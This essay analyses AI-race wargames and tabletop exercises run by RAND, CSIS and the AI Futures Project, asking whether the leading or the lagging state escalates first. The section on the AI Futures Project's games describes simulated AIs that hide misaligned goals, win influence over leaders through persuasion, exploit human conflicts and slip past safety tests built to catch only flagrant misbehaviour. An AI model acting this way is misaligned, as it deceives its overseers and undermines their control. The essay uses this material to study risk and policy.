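Frelinger and Mueller worry about the same beliefs in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about their strategy. Mueller blames the idea that AI will start improving itself explosively and that whichever state gets there first will inevitably dominate the world. Frelinger adds that a contest over expectations gives both governments many chances to misread each other, and that they create some of their fears themselves.

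Nuclear history offers a calmer precedent. In the 1950s, many people feared a surprise attack. By the late 1960s, neither superpower could expect to disarm the other by striking first, because enough of the other side's weapons would have survived. Crises became less intense, and leaders could wait a day before deciding. If the comparison holds, players whose AI programmes can survive an attack should strike less often, and so should their rivals. Organisers of a two-sided game could test this by giving half the groups dispersed, well-defended data centres.

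The comparison with nuclear weapons may not hold. Nuclear weapons that survive an attack can still deter the next one, so a state gains little by striking first. A data centre that survives an attack keeps its owner in the race, but a laggard that thinks second place is fatal may attack anyway to gain a few months. Frelinger and Mueller also doubt that governments have much control over the pace of AI. They compare the period before AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where the main thing is to keep the boat upright. Players of Intelligence Rising have much more control, because teams decide each turn how much talent to put into research. A player who attacks a leader for refusing to slow down assumes that the leader could have slowed down.

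RAND calls its findings from the early plays of Breakwater "initial observations and hypotheses". The caution is sensible, because even a lopsided result from a few plays could be chance. If laggards strike first 55% of the time, they would still strike first in all of five plays about once in 20 sets. The plays would also not be fully independent, since the same designers wrote the briefings for all of them. RAND's summary of the paper names neither the leader nor the laggard as the first to attack.

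### Tsunami

Tsunami, an earlier RAND game, covers the period that Intelligence Rising cuts short. According to RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), the game explores how both the development and the deployment of AGI affect relations between states. It simulates the choices of national leaders who must fit AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems.

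Burdette and Demelash predict that a state with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than its rival. A game that continues into deployment could test this, but someone would have to play that state and have enough time to decide what to do about a rival a year behind.

The domestic problems could make escalation more or less likely. A president who faces mass unemployment has less attention to spare for a rival's data centres. But if the rival is making the unemployment worse, or the generals are restless, an attack abroad may look attractive.

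A game's definition of AGI also affects how desperate a laggard feels. RAND defines AGI for Tsunami as human-level ability across most domains, without the self-improvement that Mueller's definition includes. A laggard whose rival has only human-level AI can hope to buy, copy or steal something similar within a few years, so it has less reason to attack early than it would under Mueller's definition. This difference alone could lead to different first moves in two games about AGI.

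A game about life after AGI is also hard to design because the designers have to make up what AGI does to an army or an economy, whereas the designer of a conventional wargame can look up how far a missile flies. Their choice can decide who attacks. The leader can strike without fearing retaliation if they rule that AGI gives its owner a reliable defence against missiles within one turn, but has little to gain from a war and much to lose if they rule that it adds a few points to economic growth.

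RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how nations might behave while AGI is developed and deployed, and about how to design such games and apply them to policy. It says the game seeks to "begin illuminating" the dynamics. In its summary, RAND describes the subjects of these lessons but does not say which state was ahead or which one acted against the other first.

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of "Day After" simulations, far more than the Breakwater and Tsunami games from the same unit. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, however, players advise a single government, so the organisers decide the rival's first move.

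### A game with a player for the AI

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast of the race to build AI that surpasses human abilities. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026), the forecast came out in April 2025 with two grim endings. In one, humanity loses control of AI, and in the other, a few executives and politicians gain more power than anyone has ever held. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who was willing to give up about two million dollars in shares when he left rather than accept a ban on criticising the company.

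The project also runs tabletop exercises. Players take the parts of the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, Europe, the community of AI safety researchers and the AI itself. Before play begins, the AI player draws the AI's goals from a set. Some goals match what its makers wanted, some conflict with it, and some are a mixture. The other players have to judge from the AI's behaviour whether they can trust it. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a dice roll decides whether a new system is safe, so no player has to deceive the others.

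The exercise that one participant described in detail started about nine months before superintelligence, with the United States ahead mainly because it had far more computing power. No country can build a chip industry in nine months, so the Chinese team has to rely on what it can do quickly, which means diplomacy, theft, sabotage or force. A game of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, covers a decade or more of game time, so the Chinese team can build up a strength of its own, as the player who saved up cyber power did.

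The leader may not have much time either. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, for a show of hands on how far ahead of its competitors a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. The typical answer was about three months. He then asked how much of that lead the company would give up to proceed more safely, and the typical answer was a third, or about one month. That is unlikely to reassure a foreign government that is considering an attack. These were guesses about companies, though, and the American lead over China could be longer than any company's lead over its domestic rivals.

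### Two cautious governments, two outcomes

The same participant played two versions of the exercise. In the first, the American government was much more competent and much more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it considered an AI catastrophe and American domination through AI equally unacceptable. Everybody else behaved roughly as the organisers expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

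The participant compared the first version to "Plan A", presumably the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models while continuing to use existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development, and for years afterwards it holds AI at the level of the best human experts. The plan also spreads computing power and robot production to other countries, so that no state or company has a monopoly. By promising the laggard a share, that provision addresses the fear that drives the runner-up's attacks in Intelligence Rising.

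The participant attributed the difference between the two games to bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, its alternative is to keep racing, probably win, and accept some risk that the AI takes over. China's alternative is to lose, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer the United States unless the United States fears a takeover. Even if China is ahead in safety research and puts all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it will still be in a weak position.

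To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose a successful pause leads to a future worth 100 points, which a treaty divides between the two countries. Without a treaty, the United States wins the race and takes all 100, unless its AI escapes control and nobody gets anything. China refuses any treaty that gives it less than 20 points, since that would amount to American domination.

| Invented case | What the US expects from racing | The least the two will accept, added together | Is a treaty possible? |
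|---|---|---|---|
| The US sees a 40% chance that its AI escapes | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| The US sees a 5% chance that its AI escapes | 95 | 115 | No |
| As above, but Chinese sabotage would stop the US programme 30% of the time | about 67 | about 87 | Yes |

China's own estimate of the danger doesn't appear in the table, because China gets nothing from the race whether or not the AI escapes. Even if China were certain that disaster was coming, it would have no way to use that certainty to get a treaty. A more frightened China might settle for five points, but in this exercise it would not accept American domination.

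China was also short of allies in the other game, in which the cautious American government proposed the pause. Even economic partners such as Brazil refused to support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. This follows from the same imbalance, since siding with one country is dangerous and brings little in return if everybody expects the other to win within months.

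In the last row of the table, China gets its treaty by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the expectation of sabotage will restrain a leader in this way. The result also suggests that a cautious laggard might escalate even if it is neither desperate nor trying to win, because a threat is its only bargaining tool. Such a threat is dangerous because the leader may not believe it until the laggard has carried out some sabotage, and may then retaliate.

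One of the organisers thought China could have been bolder by pressing harder for a deal early on, and he wanted to replay the scenario to see whether China could win. The late start left little time to negotiate, so a version that began two years before superintelligence would be a fairer test of Chinese diplomacy.

Two games with different outcomes are thin evidence that bargaining power made the difference. The AI's goals are drawn at random, and the AI in "Optimal China" sought power very actively, within some ethical limits. Friendlier goals might have let the humans win without a treaty. The players may also have differed. To separate these causes, the organisers could fix the AI's goals, play each version several times and change only which government is cautious.

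### Missiles that nobody has claimed

In the "Optimal China" game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This is an armed attack, the highest rung of the escalation ladder. The participant does not say who fired the missiles, whose data centres they hit, or whether the strike was a response to earlier sabotage. The United States was ahead in AI when the game began, but it is unclear from the account whether the leader or the laggard struck first. The participant mentions no attack in the game with the cautious American government.

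The strike succeeded, although Mazarr doubts that conventional weapons could do so much damage. If he is right, an exercise that allows such damage makes attacking look more useful than it is, and players may attack more often as a result.

The destruction also made Taiwan more valuable. Taiwan produces more new computing power than anywhere else, and each month's output was now a larger share of what was left. If Taiwan normally adds 3% to the world's computing power in a month, and missiles destroy three-quarters of the total, the same month's output adds 12%. Whoever controls the factories could then match everything that survived in a little over eight months, compared with almost three years before the strike. An attack on data centres therefore gives both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan. In Intelligence Rising, China often invaded Taiwan to get chips for the race, whereas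 in this game the attack on data centres came first.

The participant thought the same shift could happen in reality without any shooting. If someone invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip, existing chips would lose much of their value, and control of the factories would matter most. A laggard with access to those factories might catch up quickly, so a leader who saw this coming would have a reason to act against the factories first.

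### When the AI has its own interest in a fight

The AIs in the game used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The participant concluded that AIs could in effect take over by persuasion quite early, when they are very good at it but not yet superhuman, because once AIs are capable enough, everyone who matters has to have an AI adviser. This makes it harder to say who escalates first. If a president orders a strike on the advice of an AI that benefits from war, a record of the game will list the president's country as the first to attack, though the idea came from a third player on neither side.

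The leading side was also divided. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell an AI what to do. Copies of the same AI with different system prompts often came into conflict. The AI player used OpenAI's published rules for its models as a guide. To the extent that the AIs wanted to follow those rules, they put principles such as human rights above obedience to the system prompt.

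Another commenter doubted that a few AI factions could stand in for the thousands or millions of AIs that might exist in the future. The organiser replied that, roughly, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up about 20% of the world's total at the start of the game and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled around 90% of the computing power, the money and the access to powerful people. With resources this concentrated, an attack on one company could change the balance of the whole race, which makes that company a tempting target for whoever is behind.

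The American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided, and not for a steady pursuit of power. The leader in this game pressed on partly because it trusted its own tests. A laggard that doubted them would have had a reason to attack whatever the leader's intentions, much like a Chinese team in Intelligence Rising that expects a careless American company to lose control of its AI.

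The participant wasn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. How persuasive an AI is in the game depends on the person playing it and on the facilitator's rulings. If the facilitator lets the AI's arguments succeed easily, there will be more unintended wars.

The organisers also had a view beforehand about who attacks. According to ITmedia's summary of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project expects that when one country or company gets close to superintelligence, rival states will have strong motives to attack before it deploys the system, and might use cyberattacks, sabotage data centres or go to conventional war. The project is arguing for a treaty, and a game in which the race ends badly without one supports its case. This doesn't mean that the organisers steered the play, but the people who ran Intelligence Rising had the same expectation. Agreement between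 the two groups would be more informative if one of them had initially expected the leader to strike.

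## Exercises in which players advise one government

In Breakwater, either country can attack first. In RAND's far more numerous Day After AGI exercises, the organisers script China's part, so the exercises are useful for studying how people in Washington reason when they believe China is pulling ahead. Some players have held the jobs they are playing.

### How a Day After AGI exercise works

RAND runs these exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential. Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Smith and colleagues, who describe the method in detail, ask only for "light roleplay". A player assigned to the Treasury should represent its interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary.

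The crisis unfolds over two scripted turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information. The players question the expert, argue about aims and discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up. The second turn opens with another briefing, which usually describes a worse situation. The players again debate what to recommend to the president, and the facilitator asks them to judge their earlier advice given what they now know. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to find steps that might have prevented it.

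The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that politics and technology have otherwise hardly changed. Smith and colleagues chose crises because they expect Washington to make most of its AGI policy in response to particular incidents, as the effects of AGI seem to them too uncertain for much to happen beforehand. An exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation, which suits busy officials and lets RAND repeat it with many groups. Around October 2025, when RAND published its first report on the exercises, team member Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per run.

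In RAND's method, a notetaker records which issues the players' decisions depended on, which capabilities they wished they had, and which plans they wanted ready in advance. Analysts then look for points that recur across runs. RAND didn't design the method to measure escalation. Nobody counts how many players wanted to attack something, so the reports refer only to "many" or "some" participants, while a study of first moves would need a number. Girven gives the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly describes what the notes can support.

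The prepared courses of action also steer the discussion. If the staff paper includes a plan to sabotage a Chinese system, a player will probably argue for it. Otherwise, a player has to come up with the idea within two hours and without staff support.

### Cyber Surprise

In this scenario, American intelligence agencies have for years had access to Chinese networks through software flaws. They then learn that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse and write code and repair its weaknesses. As LING MAO comes into use, the flaws disappear at unprecedented speed and the Americans start to lose access.

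Over the following week, a wave of cyberattacks hits American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling cyber disruption just before a major typhoon, threatening its chip production and communications. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but does not prove it. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, an AI may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion.

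*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on its Cyber Surprise scenario, describes six sessions in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. RAND also lists the scenario among the five in its synthesis of 26 games, which ran from June 2025 to February 2026.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures. Some wanted to sabotage LING MAO, and some wanted to exploit any remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Stealing the model would be spying, which is less escalatory than sabotage. Exploiting the remaining access could be either, depending on whether the Americans copied files or damaged systems.

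Several players framed the choice as "use it or lose it". The phrase is familiar from nuclear strategy, where a commander who expects to lose his missiles to an enemy strike has a reason to fire them first. Here, the players were about to lose a way into Chinese computers. They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power more than a temporary setback, and thought such a shift could justify risking retaliation.

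A made-up example shows how a closing window can overturn a sensible preference for waiting. Suppose a strike on LING MAO gains 60 points if Beijing ordered the cyberattacks and loses 40 if it didn't, and the players think there is a 60% chance that it did. Striking now is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 20. Waiting until investigators are certain is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36, because the players would then strike only if Beijing were guilty, so they should wait.

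Now suppose LING MAO closes a fifth of the remaining holes every week, and the benefit of a strike shrinks in proportion. After six weeks about 26% of the access is left, and waiting is worth only 9. The players should strike at once, although they are no surer of Beijing's guilt than before. With these numbers, waiting is better only if proof arrives within about two and a half weeks. The deadline would matter much less if the United States had other ways of learning what China was doing or of damaging LING MAO later.

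The players were also unsure how far behind they were, or whether they were behind at all, because they had no reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed. Missing information about China is normal in a crisis, but a real president could get some of the missing information about American models by calling the companies. Not having it may have made the players more frightened than their position warranted.

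### Who would have gone first in Cyber Surprise

If the players wanted to sabotage LING MAO simply because it was closing holes in its own software, which is not a hostile act, the United States would have been the first country to move from spying to sabotage. If they wanted to sabotage it because of the cyberattacks a week later, they were responding to an attack, or at least thought they might be.

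The newsletter doesn't tie the arguments for sabotage to either stage. It links them to the possibility that China had gained a decisive cyber advantage, which suggests that the loss of position was a major reason and the attacks were perhaps an additional one. It also doesn't report how many of the six groups recommended sabotage in their final advice to the president, a much harder step than arguing for it in discussion.

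The scenario assumes that the Americans were already inside Chinese networks when it began, so they had moved first on the lowest rung of the escalation ladder. No player seems to have treated this as an escalation, though a Chinese reader of the same script probably would.

Sabotage could have been especially unwise because the origin of the attacks was uncertain. If an AI had escaped its operators, they would be the people best placed to stop it, and an American attack on their systems might leave them unable to do so. If a third party was responsible, sabotage would give it the conflict it wanted.

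### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis that starts earlier than the one in Cyber Surprise, where the rival already has a dangerous system. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend 200 billion dollars on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

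The players' advice depended on how much of an advantage they thought would come from reaching AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. That judgement also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but undermine stability between the two countries in a crisis.

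The players also disagreed about the dangers of AI itself. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. This split resembles the difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma.

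An invented example shows why beliefs about a lasting advantage matter so much. Suppose getting AGI first is worth 10 points a month for as long as the lead lasts, and an aggressive step secures the lead but adds a risk of war equivalent to losing 200 points. A six-month lead is worth 60 points, too few to justify the step, while a ten-year lead is worth 1,200. An adviser who sees a 5% chance of the ten-year lead, and otherwise expects six months, values the lead at 117 points and advises against the step. An adviser who sees a 20% chance values it at 288 and advises taking it. Two advisers who both think a lasting lead unlikely can therefore reasonably give opposite advice.

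The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable first-mover advantage, and they weren't sure how to check either China's timetable or the American company's claim. Much of their advice didn't involve attacking anyone. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. "Aggressive" in RAND's summary may cover an emergency programme at home as well as sabotage abroad, so the result doesn't show how many players wanted to strike.

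It is also hard to tell whether players' beliefs about first-mover advantage shaped their policy preferences or the reverse. RAND says the beliefs motivated the advice, but a player who arrives wanting to be tough on China may be more easily convinced that a lead would be permanent. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that American analysts expect the lead to last and the other half that the analysts expect rivals to catch up within six months.

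Of these exercises, Two Moonshots comes closest to casting Americans as the leader. In the first turn they face a rival that might overtake them within a year, and in the second their own country may already have won. The reason Burdette and Demelash give for a leader to strike should therefore appear in the second turn, when the United States might want to keep its monopoly. Predd and colleagues' published takeaways don't separate the two turns on this point. A comparison would have been useful but imperfect, since players would enter the second turn after an hour of worrying about China.

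### Robot Insurgency and the question of who did it

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the choice of target depends heavily on the suspect. The first turn reports a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred responses were incompatible.

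| Suspected attacker | Response the players thought it called for |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war, and act assertively to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

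In the second turn, AI agents turn out to be responsible. A government that had already blamed China and begun to mobilise around Taiwan would have taken the first hostile step between the two states, in response to something China hadn't done, and would now need China's help. Players in all four groups said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that it would be useful to set up a back channel to Beijing before such a crisis.

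The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive action. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military networks and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Doubt about who launched an attack can also slow escalation. In mock crisis games described on the website The Republic of Agora (2025), players facing attacks in scenarios about China and Russia held back from quick retaliation because, as one said, "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Players in Cyber Surprise may have behaved differently because a government can retaliate next month as easily as this week, whereas an opening in a rival's network may be gone by then. If so, better tools for tracing attacks would calm the crisis over Los Angeles more than the one over LING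 MAO. Smith and colleagues say they may give players such tools in future runs of Robot Insurgency, which would test the prediction for Los Angeles but not for LING MAO.

Robot Insurgency also gives a breakdown of the players in RAND's four groups, who total 50. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group of 11 consisted entirely of officials. Another had one official among 12 players, most of them junior analysts. The report doesn't compare the officials' advice with the analysts', which would have been useful because the all-official group most resembles a real committee.

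### What the organisers decide in advance

The script's influence is clearest in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. In seven runs between June 2025 and April 2026, former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers advised the president while China spread propaganda that played on American anger about AI. The Chinese campaign then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence and sabotage quickly enough to respond.

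| Exercise | Runs | What happens first in the script | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI closes the holes that American spies use | Cyberattacks of uncertain origin hit the United States and Taiwan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a 12-month programme to reach AGI | An American company claims to have reached it |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Cyberattack by an unknown party | Investigators trace it to AI agents acting on their own |
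| Societal Warfare | 7 | Chinese propaganda exploits grievances about AI | Physical attacks on American AI infrastructure |

None of the four stories opens with an American attack on Chinese AI. China strikes first in every run of Societal Warfare because RAND wrote the story that way, so a count of first strikes would only reflect the script. The organisers' choices were reasonable, because they wanted to find out what Washington lacks in an emergency, and an emergency that starts abroad is a natural way to do that.

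The absence of a Chinese team may make the American players seem more inclined to attack than they would be against a live opponent. In Intelligence Rising, a player who proposes a treaty gets an answer, and sometimes a deal. In a Day After AGI exercise, nobody plays China, so an offer can neither succeed nor fail within the turn. That leaves the committee little to say about it, while a plan for sabotage gives them plenty to discuss. However, a Chinese team might also make the players more aggressive by lying to them.

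The argument about closing windows would also apply to a Chinese committee. American officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, has spent years establishing itself inside American communications, energy, transport and water systems, apparently so that it can disrupt them in a conflict. An American AI that repaired those systems would give Beijing the same choice that RAND's players faced over LING MAO. The organisers could write that version and ask players to advise Xi Jinping.

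Running both versions would show whether Americans give bolder advice to their own president than to an imagined Chinese leader. It wouldn't show which country moves first, because the rival's moves would be scripted in both.

### Members of Congress against a program

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a different type of one-sided game, in which members and staff of two House committees played through a Taiwan crisis against the program Red Kraken. The players included the Republican representatives Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

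The game was about a war over Taiwan in which both attack and defence relied partly on AI, and it did not include a race to AGI. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as AI software that plans the movement of goods. A side won a target in a move if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

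In the first of three moves CSIS describes, the American team spread its defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport hubs, so the program attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT services that connect shippers, carriers and government customers. In the last move, it attacked the data that logistics systems use to forecast demand and schedule cargo, which the Americans had left undefended.

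CSIS concludes that the program adapted well, but the rules make some success almost certain for whoever chooses second. Suppose each side has 40 tokens and there are ten targets. If the defender puts four tokens on every target, the attacker can put seven on each of five targets and win those five. If the defender puts eight on each of five targets, the attacker can take the five empty ones for 15 tokens and still win two of the defended ones. The defender would need 38 tokens on each target, or 380 in total, to keep the attacker out everywhere. The real budgets were presumably different, but an attacker who sees the defences first can win some targets under almost any budget.

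CSIS also says that the game showed how effectively a trained program can mimic Beijing. The evidence is that the program's moves resembled those of Volt Typhoon and another Chinese group, Silk Typhoon. But the designers had trained it on past Chinese operations, so some resemblance was to be expected whether or not Beijing would act the same way in 2027. A record of documented operations also omits every occasion when China could have attacked and decided not to, so a program trained on it will be better at choosing a target than at judging whether to attack at all.

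The story's opening also departs from current intelligence. The crisis takes place in the summer of 2027, but American spy agencies assessed earlier in 2026 that China isn't planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to Defense One. The scenario can still be useful for training, which often benefits from unlikely emergencies.

The Americans did have one decision that could have led to escalation. They had to consider whether moving US forces would deter China or provoke it. Reporters received a summary of the scenario, but the organisers asked them to leave before play started so that the lawmakers could speak freely. CSIS's published account covers the defence of ports and software but not what the lawmakers decided about the troops, the choice that matters most for escalation.

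Before the closed session, McCaul, one of the players, said that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI, which he didn't think was very long. He also worried about the destruction that Anthropic's Mythos model could cause in the wrong hands. We would learn more about first strikes from an exercise in which he has to decide how to keep the narrow US lead than from one in which he defends a port.

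### What governments make public

Governments also organise AI exercises, and the published accounts usually give the hosts, a scenario outline and the resulting policy. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that US federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms had run their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a day of scenarios in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, describes its findings as preliminary and recommends that governments immediately prepare for the most difficult scenarios.

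The US Army has also brought in technology companies. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, describes a half-day event with US Cyber Command among the partners. The discussion starts after an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis has used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders can respond, and the participants look for existing AI tools that might help.

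After AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, which was set in 2027, the Army began to consider giving its own AI agents more autonomy in wartime, Breaking Defense reported. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army, suggested that the right degree of human involvement might vary with the situation. The idea concerns the defence of the Army's networks. But if a future policy let those agents counterattack the machines attacking them, a program could commit the first act of sabotage in a crisis without a meeting of principals, under a permission that officials had granted months earlier.

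RAND has also used its method with serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. They deal with the misuse of AI rather than a race between states, so they add little about who moves first. They do show that European governments will send senior officials to such an exercise and let the organisers publish findings.

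In May 2026, Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, hosted a gathering with RAND that included a "cyber surprise" exercise. The participants were senior national security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff from both parties and leaders of several AI laboratories. They may have been the best-placed group to play Cyber Surprise because, unlike the players in the 2025 sessions, they could have known roughly how good American models were at finding and repairing flaws. RAND's synthesis of 26 games stops in February 2026, so it doesn't include their decisions.

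Governments normally keep their own war-planning games secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon or the Chinese military has already rehearsed an attack on the other's data centres. Officials also have reason to be discreet because published findings can affect the rivalry. Chinese analysts can read that former American security officials, told that China had a better cyber system, argued for wrecking it. They might conclude that such a system needs stronger protection, or that it would be safer to hide its existence for as long as possible. Hiding it would leave the next American committee with even less information than the players had about LING MAO.

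## Controlled experiments with expert players and language models

RAND's groups gave conflicting advice about the same crisis, but they had different members and their conversations happened to go differently, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. A randomised experiment solves this by keeping the crisis fixed and randomly choosing which teams get a version with one feature changed.

A controlled experiment needs many teams. Suppose 20% of teams attack when told that their country is ahead in AI and 40% attack when told that it is behind. An experiment needs about 160 teams, 80 in each version, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that gap at the usual statistical threshold. With six people to a team, that is 960 experts. The two main experiments with experts described below had 29 people and 21 teams, respectively. Researchers can easily simulate this many teams with language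 models, which explains the models' popularity.

### A rival of unknown strength

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that its Futures Lab ran in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, all played Green State, which has promised to defend a small ally, Orange State. Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival, disputes a stretch of sea with Orange State.

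CSIS randomly assigned the players to two rooms and gave both the same briefing, apart from one intelligence estimate. One room learned how far Purple State had built AI into its forces and decision-making, and that the two rivals were about equal. The other room knew that Purple State had such systems but not how good they were or how it used them.

CSIS wrote all of Purple State's moves in advance, each more severe than the last. After a first round of tension, Purple State fired missiles at two of the ally's bases and killed four Green State advisers. In the third round, it launched widespread strikes on both countries, hitting satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

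In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. Players in the two rooms didn't differ significantly in the mix of responses they chose or in the responses' average severity. Later, they also didn't differ significantly in which parts of Purple State's forces they wanted to hit or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. CSIS concluded that the level of AI had no observable effect on strategy.

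One comparison did show a difference between the two rooms. After the wide strikes in the third round, the players who didn't know their rival's AI level chose a more aggressive conventional response, arguing for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard enough to end the fighting. The players in the other room preferred limited strikes that left Purple State a way out.

With only twenty-nine players, the experiment can't confidently rule out an effect. If half the players in one room had favoured a strike, more than 90% of the other room would have had to favour it for a standard test to be likely to detect the difference. The positive result is also weak, because CSIS made about six comparisons. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about one in four. The players in each room also talked to each other, so one persuasive person could have swayed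 the whole room.

But the first-round choices are weak evidence of the same pattern. On a severity scale from 1 to 6, 60% of the choices in the uninformed room were at level 3, compared with 36% in the informed room. The informed room chose the mildest level 10 times, and the uninformed room 4 times. CSIS thinks the uninformed players were probing Purple State's capabilities. This makes the third-round result a little more believable, since players who start by probing might well act more severely later.

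The players in Cyber Surprise also lacked reliable information about their rival's AI, and many argued for sabotage. The CSIS result suggests that a good estimate of LING MAO's abilities might have calmed them, even if it had put LING MAO on par with the American systems. The CSIS result can't show who escalates first, because Purple State did so in every game.

### Bargaining with a rival who is getting stronger

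CSIS varied what players knew about their rival, but who attacks first depends more on whether a player's position is about to improve or get worse. Political scientists have studied this in laboratory experiments where people divide a resource and can fight over it.

They call the difficulty a commitment problem because nothing will hold a rising side to its promises once it is strong, and the declining side knows this.

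*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) studies a game in which two players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. The model predicts that players will waste more of the resource when they are more likely to meet again, which is the reverse of the usual textbook result for repeated games.

An invented example shows why. Two players divide 100 points every round. A war would permanently destroy 20 of those points and give the winner the other 80 every round from then on. The declining player would win a war today 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time from the next round on. Once it is weak, its rival will offer it no more than the 24 points a round it could expect from fighting. The most the rival can offer today is all 100 points.

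If each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the players can expect two rounds. Fighting is then worth 2 × 56 = 112 to the declining player, and accepting the 100 points is worth 100 + 24 = 124, so it keeps the peace. If the chance of another round is 80%, they can expect five rounds. Fighting is then worth 280 and peace 196, so no offer can prevent the war. Fighting becomes the better choice for the declining player when the chance of another round rises above about 58%. A similar effect may explain why repeated play also made matters worse in Root's model of the AI race.

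In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some subjects to conditions that create a commitment problem, so that any difference in bargaining would come from those conditions. *Rationalist Experiments on War* turns Fearon's proposed causes of war into laboratory games and tests whether people play as the theory says they should. It also analyzes Japan's calculations before the Pacific War, the case that Mueller compares to a laggard with nothing left to hope for.

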